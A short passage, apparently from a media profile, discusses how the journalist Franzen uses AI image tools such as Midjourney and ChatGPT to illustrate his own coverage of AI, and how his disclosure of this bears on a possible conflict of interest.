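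Franzen also takes part in the scene he writes about. He has an AI-art newsletter, Prompt Scene, and promises on his site that its profiles are "short, punchy, well-sourced". He also illustrates his journalism with AI. The filmmaking essay has an image credited to Midjourney, and he made the header for the DeepSeek article with ChatGPT. He told readers this while arguing that image generation was one of ChatGPT's advantages. Using the tools gives him first-hand knowledge of them, but it also makes him a satisfied customer of a company he covers. Readers of the DeepSeek article could take this into account because he disclosed it.
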